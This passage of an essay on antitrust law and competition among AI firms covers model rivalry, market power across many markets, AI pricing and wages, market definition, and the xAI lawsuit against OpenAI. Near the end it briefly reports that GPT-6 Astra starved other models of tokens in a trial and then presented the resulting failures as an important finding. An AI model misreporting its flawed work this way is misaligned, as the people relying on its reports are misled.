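Followers put pressure on the leaders mainly through open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable computers can run them. Many cloud companies can then sell access to the same model, which keeps its price down. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best proprietary models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a gap of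 six to seven months in cybersecurity. Goldstein and Salib's estimate of about six months holds up well.

When models improve this fast, a few months can still make a large difference. In October, Artificial Analysis put Kimi 12 points behind the leader, compared with 3 points on the previous version of its index. Kimi's developer had not yet published the model's weights, and the best models with published weights were 26 points behind. The new version of the index uses different tests, so the wider gap does not necessarily mean that followers have slowed down.

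A slightly older model is good enough for many jobs. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two open models could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had raised Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion.

The price of a given level of capability is falling quickly. In 2025 OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model and then $1.25 for GPT-5, which was better. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task. But the best model has become more expensive. Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with $10.04 for October's leader. Falling prices are also weaker evidence of competition than they seem, since a monopolist whose costs drop sharply will usually cut its price too.

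### Rival models and loyal users

Critics can accept all this and still object that close competition between models does not make users switch. ChatGPT had about 75% of the US chatbot market in December 2025, according to figures Barnett cites, even though the lead in model quality had changed many times in the previous two years. ICLE also acknowledged in 2024 that new chatbots from Google and Meta had done little to reduce ChatGPT's lead. A firm in that position might be able to raise its price or lower its quality without losing many users, regardless of how its model ranks. Goldstein and Salib do not fully address this problem, because they deliberately leave out firms that control both a model and other layers of the industry.

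Barnett's figures also support the reply that controlling distribution does not guarantee users. In the same month, Microsoft's Copilot had 9.4% of the market and Google's Gemini almost 6%, even though the two companies owned Windows, Office, Android and the leading search engine. OpenAI owned nothing comparable, but it did have a deal to put ChatGPT on Apple's devices.

Developers seem more willing than consumers to use alternatives. Cloutier and colleagues note that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for other businesses, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, about twice what OpenAI's developer service handled in late March.

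If a firm keeps its users through exclusive contracts or default placements, a plaintiff can challenge those agreements under existing law. The reply is weakest when people stay because their assistant already has information about their work and habits, since there may be no exclusive contract for a court to cancel.

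## The view that market-by-market law misses power that comes from breadth

The arguments so far are about whether a firm has excluded rivals from a particular market, or whether customers in that market can switch to another AI system. Some writers think that looking at one market at a time misses power that comes from breadth. An AI firm might have a modest share of each of fifty markets, dominate none of them, and still be a supplier that almost every business has to deal with. The market shares below are invented.

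| Market | AI firm's share | Largest rival's share |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tools | 28% | 35% |
| Contract review | 22% | 41% |
| Translation | 30% | 24% |
| Customer service software | 26% | 31% |
| Bookkeeping software | 19% | 45% |
| Each of 45 other markets | 25% | 35%, a different company each time |

The AI firm's shares all fall below the usual US and European thresholds for monopoly power or dominance. They average 25%, and in almost every market another company is larger. Suppose each business buys products in twelve of the fifty markets and has an independent 25% chance of choosing the AI firm in each one. The chance that a business never chooses the AI firm is 0.75 to the power of 12, or about 3%, so the firm has about 97% of businesses as customers, while the leading bookkeeping company has fewer than half.

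That figure depends on businesses choosing suppliers separately in each market. If they prefer to buy everything from one supplier, the AI firm might serve only a quarter of them, but those customers would rely on it for all twelve tasks.

A firm can have many customers without having power over them. The average business in the example uses the AI firm for three tasks, and for each task it can switch to rivals that together have about three-quarters of the market. Replacing three products costs more than replacing one, but it also avoids three price increases. The AI firm gains extra power only if leaving it entirely costs more than the three switches would cost separately. This could happen if, for instance, its assistant draws on a company's contracts to answer that company's customers, and separate products could not.

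The AI firm may also supply its competitors. If a third of its rivals' sales come from products that run on its model, half of all sales in each market come from products that use its technology, while its own share of sales is still 25%.

People who worry about a firm that operates across many markets often conflate three claims: that antitrust law cannot detect the firm's power, that it detects the power too late, and that size across markets is harmful even if the firm excludes nobody. A better measure of power would help with the first problem but would not address the harm from a firm whose size is lawful.

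### Power that narrow markets may hide

Stucke and Ezrachi (2025), in *Ecosystems, Antitrust Errors & the Numerator Bias*, argue that US courts overlook much of the power of Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. They attribute this power to ecosystems, meaning sets of connected products, services and platforms under one company's control, rather than to any single product.

Courts usually make a plaintiff define a market before they consider much else, and their methods tend to produce narrow markets. The hypothetical monopolist test stops widening a group of products once a sole seller of them could profitably raise the price. Courts also use practical signs from Brown Shoe, a 1962 Supreme Court case, such as whether a product has distinct customers or prices. Both methods look for substitutes, and a tablet does not replace a phone, so iPhones and iPads will usually fall into separate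 markets even though about 60% of iPhone users also use an iPad. Any advantage Apple gains from selling both is then hard to see in either market alone.

According to Stucke and Ezrachi, several advantages cross market boundaries. The owner of an ecosystem collects data from all its services. Uber can see where its riders travel, but the owner of the ecosystem Uber works in has a broader view of the same people. The owner also decides which outside products work with its own, sets rules that sellers cannot negotiate, and can block innovations that threaten it. A customer might be able to avoid one platform but not the whole ecosystem.

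They think a court should be able to skip market definition when it has direct evidence that a firm behaves like a monopolist, since the Sherman Act does not require that step. They see ample evidence of this kind in one monopolization case against Apple, yet the trial court spent much of its opinion defining the market. They also cite the law professor Louis Kaplow, who argues that nobody can choose the right market without first estimating the power that market definition is supposed to reveal.

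Only part of this argument applies to the AI firm in the table. Apple controls how app developers reach iPhone users, so it can charge them fees and set their rules. A firm that only sells translation and bookkeeping has no such control. It could gain some if its assistant began choosing which airlines and shops its users buy from.

In *Synthetic futures and competition law*, Lianos calls AI and similar technologies "omni-use" because firms adapt them to many settings and industries, and he argues that this creates feedback loops between markets. For example, an AI firm that handles customer complaints might learn which billing errors are common and use that knowledge to improve its bookkeeping product. The new bookkeeping customers might then buy its customer service software too. The firm's market shares would not show this connection until they had already changed because of it. How often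 this happens is uncertain, because data from one market may be of little use in another, as the International Center for Law & Economics argued about travel.

The best reply to the claim that the law misses this power is that if a firm has real power, some group of customers must be paying more or accepting worse terms because they have no good alternative. A plaintiff can define a market around those customers. If the AI firm's strength lies in supplying its competitors, the plaintiff can allege a market for models, where the firm's share may be much higher than 25%. Stucke and Ezrachi themselves report that European agencies and courts have started to consider ecosystems when they define markets and assess power. That suggests the problem lies more in US case law than in judging power market by market.

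Stucke and Ezrachi also warn against overcorrecting. Most US antitrust enforcement comes from private plaintiffs, who would have an incentive to call every large technology company an ecosystem if courts treated that as a sign of monopoly. Judges might then show what Stucke and Ezrachi call the numerator bias, focusing on the size of the ecosystem (the numerator) and neglecting whatever limits its power, such as rivals inside or outside it (the denominator). A judge who considered only the numerator in the invented example, the 97%, would ignore the other suppliers, which have three-quarters of the sales in the average market.

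### Acting before the harm is certain

A court that recognizes power across markets only once it is obvious may be unable to undo it. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, report that many competition officials have admitted to them that their agencies missed or underestimated the forces that made the largest technology companies so powerful. They conclude that keeping a market open is far easier than reopening it. As evidence, they cite the nearly $200 billion rise in Meta's value in one day in early 2024, just after US senators had berated its chief executive and promised new regulation. They infer that investors saw no threat to Meta's dominance. But a share price reflects expected profits, which can rise for many reasons, so this is weak evidence about the law.

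Lianos makes a more careful case for acting early. An authority can normally weigh the harm from a practice by its probability. With a new technology, it may not know the probabilities or even all the possible outcomes, and the harm may be irreversible. He argues that authorities should then apply the precautionary principle, which lets them act on weaker evidence when the possible harm is serious. They would sometimes restrict a harmless firm to avoid missing a dangerous one. Their response should be proportionate to how plausible and severe the threat is, and they should proceed in steps so they can learn as they go. For example, an authority might make the AI firm in the table report even its smallest acquisitions, long before considering a breakup. Germany's section 19a and the EU's Digital Markets Act already let authorities restrain some large digital firms without waiting for a finding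 of abuse.

The best reply is that early warnings can be wrong, as one about AI already has been. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the most advanced models tend toward natural monopoly. They expected strong competition among less capable models but only a few producers at the frontier. Because the models have so many uses, they wrote, AI firms do more than compete in or for a single market: "in the limit, they may compete for the entire economy." They wanted authorities to stop the leading firms from extending their power into products built on their models, and thought these firms might need to be regulated like public utilities.

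Fourteen months later, in *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) counted 16 AI developers with models better than the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of its rivals when they first wrote. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. In side-by-side comparisons judged by users, OpenAI's leading model had only a 57.7% chance of beating the fourth-ranked one. If governments had regulated OpenAI as a utility in 2023, they would have acted just before its rivals caught up.

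The forecast that there would be a single leader was wrong, but some of the cost assumptions behind it still hold. Training a frontier model remains very expensive, as Anthropic's recent spending suggests. Korinek and Vipra report that the computing power used in leading models grew about fourfold a year over 15 years, while spending on it grew about threefold a year.

The assumption most relevant to breadth, that one model can serve many industries at little extra cost, also holds up fairly well. The same model can plan a holiday and find errors in computer code. But Vipra and Korinek noted that a hospital group adapting a model to its needs already has treatment records, while an AI firm that wanted to offer healthcare itself would have to acquire that data. An AI firm that can supply an industry cheaply may therefore still find it expensive to replace the companies in it.

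Their assumption that running a model costs little is now weaker. By 2024 Korinek and Vipra were citing observers who thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of answering requests. The best model's price per task also rose sharply in November 2026, which suggests that the hardest requests are costly to answer, although prices can differ from costs. Higher running costs weaken the tendency toward monopoly, because a large firm's main advantage is spreading the cost of training over more customers, which matters less when each customer is expensive to serve.

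The original warning may yet prove right. As training costs rise, the market can support fewer developers unless it grows just as fast. Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback loop in research, in which the developer with the best unreleased model uses it to build the next one sooner. If that advantage grows faster than the difficulty of further progress, the leader's position could become permanent. This possibility supports cheap, reversible measures now, but not utility regulation of firms that still overtake one another every few months.

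### Size without exclusion

Crane, who teaches law at the University of Michigan, thinks antitrust law will fail even if courts see power clearly and act quickly. He expects AI firms to grow across the economy without doing anything the law forbids.

Crane's argument starts with scale, relying on the same feedback loop between users and data that Narechania and Sitaraman describe, and then adds scope. Designing a car and designing a shoe are very different jobs for people, but an AI system may be able to treat them as similar problems. A system that writes insurance policies might learn to prevent fires, then to build houses, then cars and then airplanes. Crane expects the near-limitless scalability of AI and other new technologies to leave a few "megafirms" in control of much of production. He cites a 2019 study in which an AI system did not get worse at its existing tasks as it learned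 new video games. That result is encouraging for general-purpose AI, but it is little evidence that such a system could learn to build airplanes.

Firms like these would rarely need to exclude anyone, because their products would be so much better. When they did hurt rivals, a plaintiff would struggle to prove a violation. Crane imagines an ice cream machine on a beach whose AI sets prices to maximize profit but never charges less than marginal cost, the cost of making one more ice cream. It learns to cut its price almost to that level whenever another vendor appears, and the other vendors stop coming. Because the price never falls below cost, this is not predatory pricing in the usual sense. Breadth makes a violation even harder to prove. If one model is behind a thousand products, a court that wanted to count the cost of training would have to decide how much to assign to each.

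Crane thinks breaking up the megafirms would not appeal to voters either. The United States could break up Standard Oil and AT&T with little or no loss of efficiency, but splitting an AI megafirm might mean giving up better medicines and much lower prices. Merger law would stay useful for longer, but eventually it too would matter less, because a firm that can enter any market with its own technology does not need to acquire a company already there.

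Crane therefore expects regulation to replace antitrust, probably over decades. Regulators would mainly inspect the goals that a firm gives its AI, rather than set prices as they do for electricity companies. They could order the AI to pursue social welfare and share the gains among the firm's stakeholders. Crane presents this as a forecast, not as something he wants. The forecast depends on an AI's goals being written down and easy to read. But developers shape the behavior of current general-purpose systems by training them on examples and feedback, so a regulator could read a system's instructions and still not know what it would do. Crane concedes that knowing an AI's goal does not make the results easy to predict.

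He also concedes that the benefits of scale may level off, which would leave room for several competitors. Close rivalry among the leading models suggests that they have levelled off so far, or at least that no firm has yet gained a decisive lead from them. Four firms that can each build houses, write software and sell insurance would be enormous, but customers in each market would still have four suppliers to choose from, plus any specialists that survived.

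Another reply is that past conglomerates rarely kept such power. ITT, for example, added hotels and a bakery to its telecommunications business in the 1960s but split itself into three companies in 1995. Crane cites the physicist Geoffrey West's finding that about half of publicly traded companies disappear within ten years and almost all within fifty. Digital platforms don't necessarily last either. Stucke and Ezrachi cite a count of 209 platforms that failed over twenty years, most after about five years.

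These figures are less reassuring than they look. They cover companies of every kind, few of which ever had power in many markets. West also counts an acquisition as a death, although the buyer may keep whatever power the company had. He thinks companies die partly because they narrow their range of products over time, but Crane doubts that this will apply to AI firms, which can keep putting the same technology to new uses. ITT's hotels did not make its telephones better, whereas an improvement to an AI model can help every product built on it. The history of conglomerates is good evidence against the claim that size alone makes power last, but weaker evidence against the claim that power lasts when the parts of a business improve one another.

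Even a firm that never excluded anyone could do harm through its prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that imports all its AI from a single foreign company. The country has two sectors. One, such as care work, uses no AI. The other, such as business services, has many firms with slightly different products, and each firm adopts AI either completely or not at all. A firm that adopts it no longer needs unskilled workers. Its cost per unit becomes m = sw + p, where s is the skilled labor it still needs, w is the skilled wage, and p is the AI company's fee for each use. The AI company may also charge each firm a fixed fee for access.

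The displaced workers move into care work. Each additional worker there adds less than the one before, so unskilled wages fall, and this can happen even when AI is cheap. If the AI company then raises its usage fee a little, nobody rehires the displaced workers, because a small price change does not make any firm give AI up. In a standard model, the increase would help them because businesses would use less AI and hire more people. In this model, the higher fee makes business services more expensive, which in most cases outweighs any small gain in unskilled wages. AI first lowers displaced workers' real wages, and its rising price then lowers them again, which Athey and Scott Morton call a "double harm."

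If the AI monopolist charges too much, a firm will do better by returning to human workers, who have become cheaper because other firms displaced them. In the model, the monopolist typically charges the most it can without driving firms back to human workers.

Athey and Scott Morton compare the country's real income with AI (W1) and without it (W0) as follows:

W1/W0 = (m0/m1)^a × (F/(F + f))^(a/(s − 1)) × (Y1/Y0)

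Here m0 and m1 are the cost per unit without and with AI, Y0 and Y1 are national income, and a is the share of spending that goes to the sector using AI. F is a license fee that each firm pays at home, f is the AI company's access fee, and s measures how readily customers switch between firms' products. Suppose a is 0.5, s is 3, and the access fee equals the license fee. For a given national income, the access fee then halves the number of firms, and the loss of variety alone reduces real income by 16%. AI would have to cut unit costs by about 30% to offset that loss.

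The results depend on several strong assumptions. One is that all the fees leave the country, which is more realistic for a country with no AI industry than for the United States. Profits that stayed in the country and were widely shared would raise national income. The double harm is also less certain if care work needs skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions, because unskilled workers may then gain from higher fees.

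Other economic models give conflicting results on how AI prices affect workers. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) find that an AI company that wants to keep the labor market stable should at first charge more than the profit-maximizing price, while one concerned with overall welfare should charge closer to cost. Restrepo is on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), a monopoly slows the adoption of AI and so reduces wage inequality. By contrast, *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) finds that cheaper AI displaces fewer workers because it lets firms expand. The extra unemployment in its simulations ranges from 7.2 percentage points to almost none, depending on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. That result supports the worry about expensive AI but casts doubt on the idea that cheap AI must put people out of work. However, the model holds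 wages fixed, so it cannot test whether they would fall.

Athey and Scott Morton assume a monopoly rather than showing that breadth creates one. The AI firm in the invented table could not charge a monopolist's fees if its customers had good alternatives. Breadth matters in their model because so many industries buy AI that one high fee raises costs throughout the economy.

Breadth can cause one kind of harm even without a monopoly. Vipra and Korinek warn that when many industries rely on the same model, an error or security flaw can affect all of them at once. In the example, a failure could disrupt 97% of businesses even though the AI firm has only a quarter of each market. A government could respond without antitrust law by setting reliability standards or backup requirements, much as it does for banks and power grids.

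High prices are harder to address under existing law, especially in the United States, which has no equivalent of Europe's rule against unfair prices. Athey and Scott Morton's model suggests that an authority would have to control both the usage fee and the access fee, because an AI company would respond to a limit on one by raising the other.

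## Defining a market for a product that can do almost anything

An AI firm can keep charging high fees only if its customers have no good alternative, so a court deciding whether the firm has market power has to work out what else those customers could use. Courts and agencies usually do this with the hypothetical monopolist test, which the US Department of Justice put into its merger guidelines in 1982. They start with a narrow group of products and imagine that one company sells all of them. If that company could profitably raise the price by a small but lasting amount, usually 5%, the group is a market. If too many customers would leave, the court or agency adds the closest substitute and repeats the test.

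The closest substitute for a chatbot varies from user to user. One subscriber would switch to a coding tool, another would go back to a search engine, and a third would hire a translator.

### How many customers can a monopolist lose?

A company that raises its price earns a little more from each customer who stays and loses its whole margin on each customer who leaves. The margin is what remains of the price after the cost of serving that customer. The critical loss is the share of customers at which the gain and the loss cancel out:

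critical loss = price rise ÷ (price rise + margin)

Suppose one company sells every chatbot in a country. It has 1,000 subscribers who pay $20 a month, and each costs $8 to serve. Its margin is $12 per subscriber, or 60% of the price, and it earns $12,000 a month. If it raises the price by 5%, to $21, its margin rises to $13. It then needs about 923 subscribers to earn $12,000, so it can lose about 77 subscribers, or 7.7%, without earning less. The formula gives the same answer: 5 ÷ (5 + 60) = 7.7%.

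Now suppose that 600 subscribers use the chatbot for many tasks and 400 use it only for coding. Only 3% of the first group, or 18 people, leave, because they would need several products to replace it. In the second group, 20%, or 80 people, leave because a coding tool does everything they want. The company loses 98 subscribers, or 9.8%, and its earnings fall to $11,726, so on these numbers chatbots alone are not a market.

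The plaintiff could respond by narrowing the market to the many-task users. If the company could raise the price for them alone, it would lose only 3% of them, and its earnings would rise to $12,366. Under US merger guidelines, a market can consist of customers whom a seller can single out for a higher price. An AI firm could probably identify these users from their requests, and it could reserve features such as memory and connected accounts for a more expensive plan. But some of them might give up those features for the cheaper plan, so the plaintiff would need evidence that the company could sustain separate prices.

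It could also widen the market to include coding tools. The imaginary company would then sell those too, and keep some of the programmers who left its chatbots. If 50 of the 80 moved to its coding tools and each brought in $12 a month, its earnings would be $12,326, and the wider group would pass. An AI firm with 70% of chatbots might have only 40% of this larger market. More than one group can pass the test, so both sides can offer one that does and argue over which fits the conduct at issue.

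The result depends heavily on the margin. A margin of 80% would cut the critical loss to 5.9%, and a margin of 20% would raise it to 20%. In the example, chatbots alone would pass at any margin below about 46%. AI firms may have lower margins than software companies because each request uses computing power, and lower margins would make narrow markets easier to prove. The two sides would also disagree about costs. The cost of training a model doesn't change when one subscriber leaves, so it stays out of the formula, although an AI firm might regard it as its largest expense.

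The economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro pointed out in 2003 that lawyers often misuse this formula. Companies with high margins argue that losing even a few customers would make a price increase unprofitable, so the market must be wide. But a high margin usually means that customers don't leave easily. If a firm with a 60% margin already charged its most profitable price, raising that price by 5% on its own would lose it roughly 8% of its subscribers, some of them to rival chatbots. A sole seller of all chatbots would keep the subscribers who switched to rivals, so it should lose less than 8%. The 9.8% in the example is therefore hard to believe unless AI firms are holding prices down to attract users. That is plausible in a young industry, but an economist would need to provide evidence for it.

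### When the product is free

To define a market, competition authorities often ask whether a sole seller would profit from raising its price by about 5%. This test fails when a chatbot is free, as it is for many users, because 5% of zero is zero. An authority can instead ask whether the seller would profit from making the product slightly worse, for example by showing more advertisements, answering with an older model or collecting more data. The European Commission accepted this version of the test in its 2024 notice on market definition.

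The formula still works if extra revenue or saved cost replaces the price rise. Suppose a free user brings in $1.00 a month from advertising and costs 60 cents to serve, which leaves 40 cents. If the company shows more advertisements and earns another 5 cents from each user who stays, the critical loss is 5 ÷ (5 + 40), or about 11%.

It is difficult to decide what counts as a small fall in quality. A cut in the daily limit from 40 messages to 38 is easy to measure but affects only people who send more than 38. A switch to a cheaper model could affect everyone, but many users might not notice it, and an authority could wrongly conclude that they had noticed the change and chosen to stay.

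Companies sometimes run such experiments themselves. In 2020 Google studied the effect of making its search results worse and concluded that it could reduce their quality significantly without losing search revenue. Judge Mehta treated the study as evidence of monopoly power in his 2024 ruling. AI firms constantly test changes to their products, so a plaintiff suing one could ask for similar records.

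### Cellophane and the price already charged

The hypothetical monopolist test has a weakness that matters most in monopolization cases. The usual example is the Cellophane case, which du Pont won because the Supreme Court defined the market to include all flexible packaging.

The majority in the du Pont cellophane case asked whether buyers treated other wrappings as reasonable substitutes, and looked at how much of each product was wrapped in cellophane. Cellophane covered 75% to 80% of cigarettes, 47% of fresh produce and 25% of candy, but less than 7% of bakery products. Outside cigarettes, most buyers used something else, so the majority concluded that waxed paper, glassine, foil and other films limited du Pont's power. Chief Justice Warren replied that du Pont had repeatedly cut its price while the prices of waxed paper and glassine barely moved. He argued that if those materials had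 competed closely with cellophane, their makers should have had to respond to the cuts.

Economists later identified a more basic mistake, which they call the cellophane fallacy. Suppose competition would keep the price of a wrapping at $1, but a monopolist charges $3. It stops at $3 because bakers would switch to waxed paper if it charged more. An economist who tests a 5% rise from $3 will find that too many bakers leave for the rise to be profitable, and will put waxed paper in the same market. But waxed paper is a good alternative only because the monopolist has already raised the wrapping's price so much.

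Merger cases mostly avoid the problem, because the court asks whether a deal would make competition worse than it is now. In a monopolization case, the court asks whether the firm already has market power, so today's price may be the wrong place to start. Nobody can observe the price that competition would produce, so it is hard to start from that price instead.

In AI the error could be in the opposite direction. If AI firms keep prices unsustainably low to compete for users, few subscribers will leave over a 5% increase, though they might compare alternatives more carefully if prices covered the firms' full costs. The test would then make the market look too narrow and the largest firm too powerful. A court needs to know whether current prices are unusually high or low before it can interpret how customers respond to an increase, and this is especially hard to tell with AI.

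### Grouping services that do not replace one another

A general-purpose assistant combines services that, unlike wrappings, have different purposes. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court accepted a cluster market for a similar mix of services.

When Philadelphia's second- and third-largest commercial banks tried to merge, the Supreme Court treated commercial banking as one market. That market included checking accounts, business loans, personal loans, savings accounts and trust services, even though a loan is no substitute for a checking account and some services had outside competitors, such as finance companies for personal loans. Only commercial banks offered checking accounts, and finance companies found it hard to match banks' loan rates because they borrowed some of their money from banks. Banks also kept savings customers even where other institutions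 paid more interest, because people preferred to deal with a bank. The merged bank would have had at least 30% of commercial banking in the area, and the Court blocked the merger.

Three years later the Court used the same idea in *Grinnell*, where it treated burglar and fire alarms monitored from a central station as a single market. The Court saw no barrier to combining different services in this way when the combination "reflects commercial realities".

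One argument a plaintiff suing an AI firm could make for a cluster market is that the services face similar competition, so examining them together saves time without changing the result. Courts use this reasoning in hospital cases. In 2014 a federal appeals court reviewing a hospital merger in Ohio accepted a cluster of ordinary inpatient services but kept childbirth separate, because fewer hospitals offered it. By that reasoning, coding, travel and translation probably belong in separate markets, because the AI firm has different rivals and market shares in each.

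The better argument is that people want the services together. Someone who uses an assistant all day may value one login, one bill and one record of past work, even if a specialist product does each task slightly better. Judges have recognized similar demand for buying groceries in one place. In December 2024, a federal judge in Oregon blocked Kroger's purchase of Albertsons after accepting a market for supermarkets, although shoppers can also buy bread from a baker and meat from a butcher.

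There is little evidence about assistants. Only one in five AI users has more than one AI app, according to a press report that Chan and colleagues cited. This could equally mean that most people want one assistant for everything or that most people use AI for only one thing. A court would need to know how many tasks each subscriber regularly uses the assistant for, and what subscribers do when a specialist product improves. The difficulty of moving files, habits and history would also matter, since it could make users keep an assistant for a task that another product does better.

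### xAI's chatbot market

In August 2025, Elon Musk's companies X Corp., which runs the social network X, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Apple and OpenAI in a Texas court over Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone. Their *Complaint* (2025) alleges a US market for generative AI chatbots and distinguishes chatbots from other products by their ability to respond to "the entire spectrum of potential prompts".

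This definition excludes almost every specialist product. Midjourney makes images but cannot answer general questions, coding assistants serve a single purpose, and chatbots for one industry, such as healthcare, cover few subjects. X Corp. and xAI also excluded search engines because search engines use different technology and cannot create new content. They cited an internal OpenAI strategy document that refers to an "AI chatbot space". They also asserted that a sole seller of chatbots could profitably raise the price, but gave no figures for how many users would leave. Plaintiffs rarely have such figures before they can demand the defendant's records, but X Corp. and xAI will need them to win.

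The reasoning relies on one-way substitution, meaning that a chatbot can replace a coding tool but not the reverse. Even if this is true, coding tools may still limit chatbot prices, because users decide whether to leave based on the tasks they actually do. In the example above, the 400 subscribers who used a chatbot only for coding did not need a replacement that could also plan a holiday, and their departure was enough to make the price rise unprofitable.

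One-way markets are possible, though. Suppose a sole seller of coding tools would lose 12% of its customers to chatbots after a 5% price rise, while a sole seller of chatbots would lose only 4% of its users to all other products. With a 60% margin, both face a critical loss of 7.7%. The market for coding tools would have to include chatbots, while chatbots would form a market of their own. The same AI firm could have 80% of the chatbot market and 30% of the combined market. So X Corp. and xAI may be right to exclude coding tools only if most of ChatGPT's users resemble the 600 rather than the 400.

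What people do with ChatGPT suggests that search engines are the more important exclusion. Economists from OpenAI and several universities reported in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) that about 24% of messages sought information, up from 14% a year earlier, while about 4% concerned programming. Someone looking for a fact can usually use a search engine instead. If many of those users would switch after a small price rise or a few more advertisements, the alleged market is too narrow. The two products have also become more alike, since Google now answers many searches with AI-written text and ChatGPT searches the web. OpenAI's share could change a great deal depending on whether those Google answers count as a chatbot or a search engine.

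X Corp. and xAI also argued that a chatbot built for one industry could not easily enter the general market, because its developer would need entirely new data and have to retrain its system. This is the least convincing part of their market definition, because the developer could avoid most of that work by renting a general-purpose model or running an open-weight one. It would still have to attract users, which is a barrier to entry but weak evidence of which products users see as substitutes.

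X Corp. and xAI limited the market to the United States, arguing that Americans know American brands and that foreign chatbots perform worse in English. Seven months before they sued, a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. That is evidence that Americans will try foreign chatbots, though such a brief success doesn't prove that these chatbots hold down prices. X Corp. and xAI proposed a worldwide market as an alternative.

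They also described people who use chatbots on smartphones as a separate group, since a desktop computer is no substitute for a phone. They said more than 60% of generative AI use takes place on mobile devices. But the same subscription normally works on both phones and computers, which would make it difficult to charge phone users more.

OpenAI's position looks very strong in the market that X Corp. and xAI chose. They cited an OpenAI executive's testimony that ChatGPT's US share reached 85% in 2024, and they put its share of web use at about 80%. By their count, worldwide spending on the ChatGPT app was 30 times that on rival chatbot apps combined. Few rivals had ever passed a 10% share. Shares like OpenAI's would easily support an inference of monopoly power if barriers to entry protected them.

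These figures measure different things, however. Web visits leave out people who use a chatbot through an app, and app spending leaves out people who pay nothing or pay through a website. Neither includes assistants used inside office programs. Barnett cites a later figure of about 75%, for December 2025, which suggests some decline, though it may come from a different method.

X Corp. and xAI also offered direct evidence of power: OpenAI documents that showed a plan to double the price of its Plus subscription over four years. They argued that such a plan would be unfeasible unless OpenAI controlled prices across the market. But a firm without such control might plan to double a low introductory price because it expects the product to become much better, or because it expects rivals to raise their prices too. The plan would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had expected to keep its users even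 with rivals' prices unchanged.

### From two defendants to one

No court has yet decided whether this market exists. Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the suit in late 2025, but he said his order was not a judgment on the merits and left factual disputes for later, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp’s lawsuit for now*. Apple had argued that the agreement was not exclusive and that "choosing one partner first is not unlawful".

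In September 2026 X Corp. and xAI asked the judge to dismiss their claims against Apple but continued their case against OpenAI (Constantin 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims*). Neither side disclosed the terms of their settlement. OpenAI filed an emergency motion to see the settlement, arguing that it might undermine the remaining claims (Law360, *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*). The court refused because it did not consider the settlement relevant to the case against OpenAI (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*).

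A jury in Fort Worth will hear the case in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a Reuters report. Apple's departure probably makes the chatbot market more important. The original suit also alleged a smartphone monopoly, so the plaintiffs could rely on a more conventional market, in which Apple had a 65% US share. Against OpenAI alone, they need the jury to accept a market that no US court has yet recognized after a trial.

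### Is there an AI market at all?

ICLE, the research organization that warned regulators against treating AI as one market, makes the case in a book chapter, *What Is the Relevant Product Market in AI?* The chapter argues that, strictly, there is no "AI market", because AI is not one technology. It recommends that an authority first consider how AI systems differ, and then what each has in common with tasks that people perform with their own intelligence. For example, a tax adviser might belong in the same market as an AI tax assistant, while a system that recommends songs would not.

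This is right about broad labels, but it doesn't settle the Texas case. X Corp. and xAI excluded most AI products from their alleged market and kept chatbots, which people buy as a single subscription. An economist could accept that AI is many technologies and still find that a sole seller of chatbots could raise its price. The comparison with human work is more useful because it identifies possible competitors that the complaint doesn't discuss.

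How much those competitors matter depends partly on whether AI can do the work. Epoch AI has tested this on tasks its own staff perform, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. It graded the results by the standards it applies to employees, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on average in October 2026. They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that required judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small trial on other models, it allowed them too few tokens, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

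Hong repeated the tests in November with newer models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of capability. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center, so for a customer who needs that analysis, AI and a contractor are already substitutes. For most of the other work, Epoch would still need a person to find and correct the mistakes, so it would buy AI to help its staff rather than replace them.

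The market's boundary moves one task at a time. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A court that placed all of graphic design in or out of the market would miss such changes.

The Remote Labor Index gives a second measure, based on 240 real freelance projects worth a combined $144,000 in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's work and count the projects on which the AI's version is at least as good, as explained in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best AI agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index began and 16.1% about eight months later, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can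 now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

These results show where AI can do a person's job, but the hypothetical monopolist test depends on whether customers would switch to human work after a small price rise. The projects in the index are worth an average of $600. If an AI agent could do one for $30, a 5% price rise would add $1.50, and hardly anyone would hire a freelancer to avoid it. Competition from AI might force freelancers to cut their prices, but they would do little to hold down the price of AI. This is one-way substitution again, and it limits the comparison that ICLE recommends, because human work might stop an AI monopolist from charging $500 for a project but not from charging $60.

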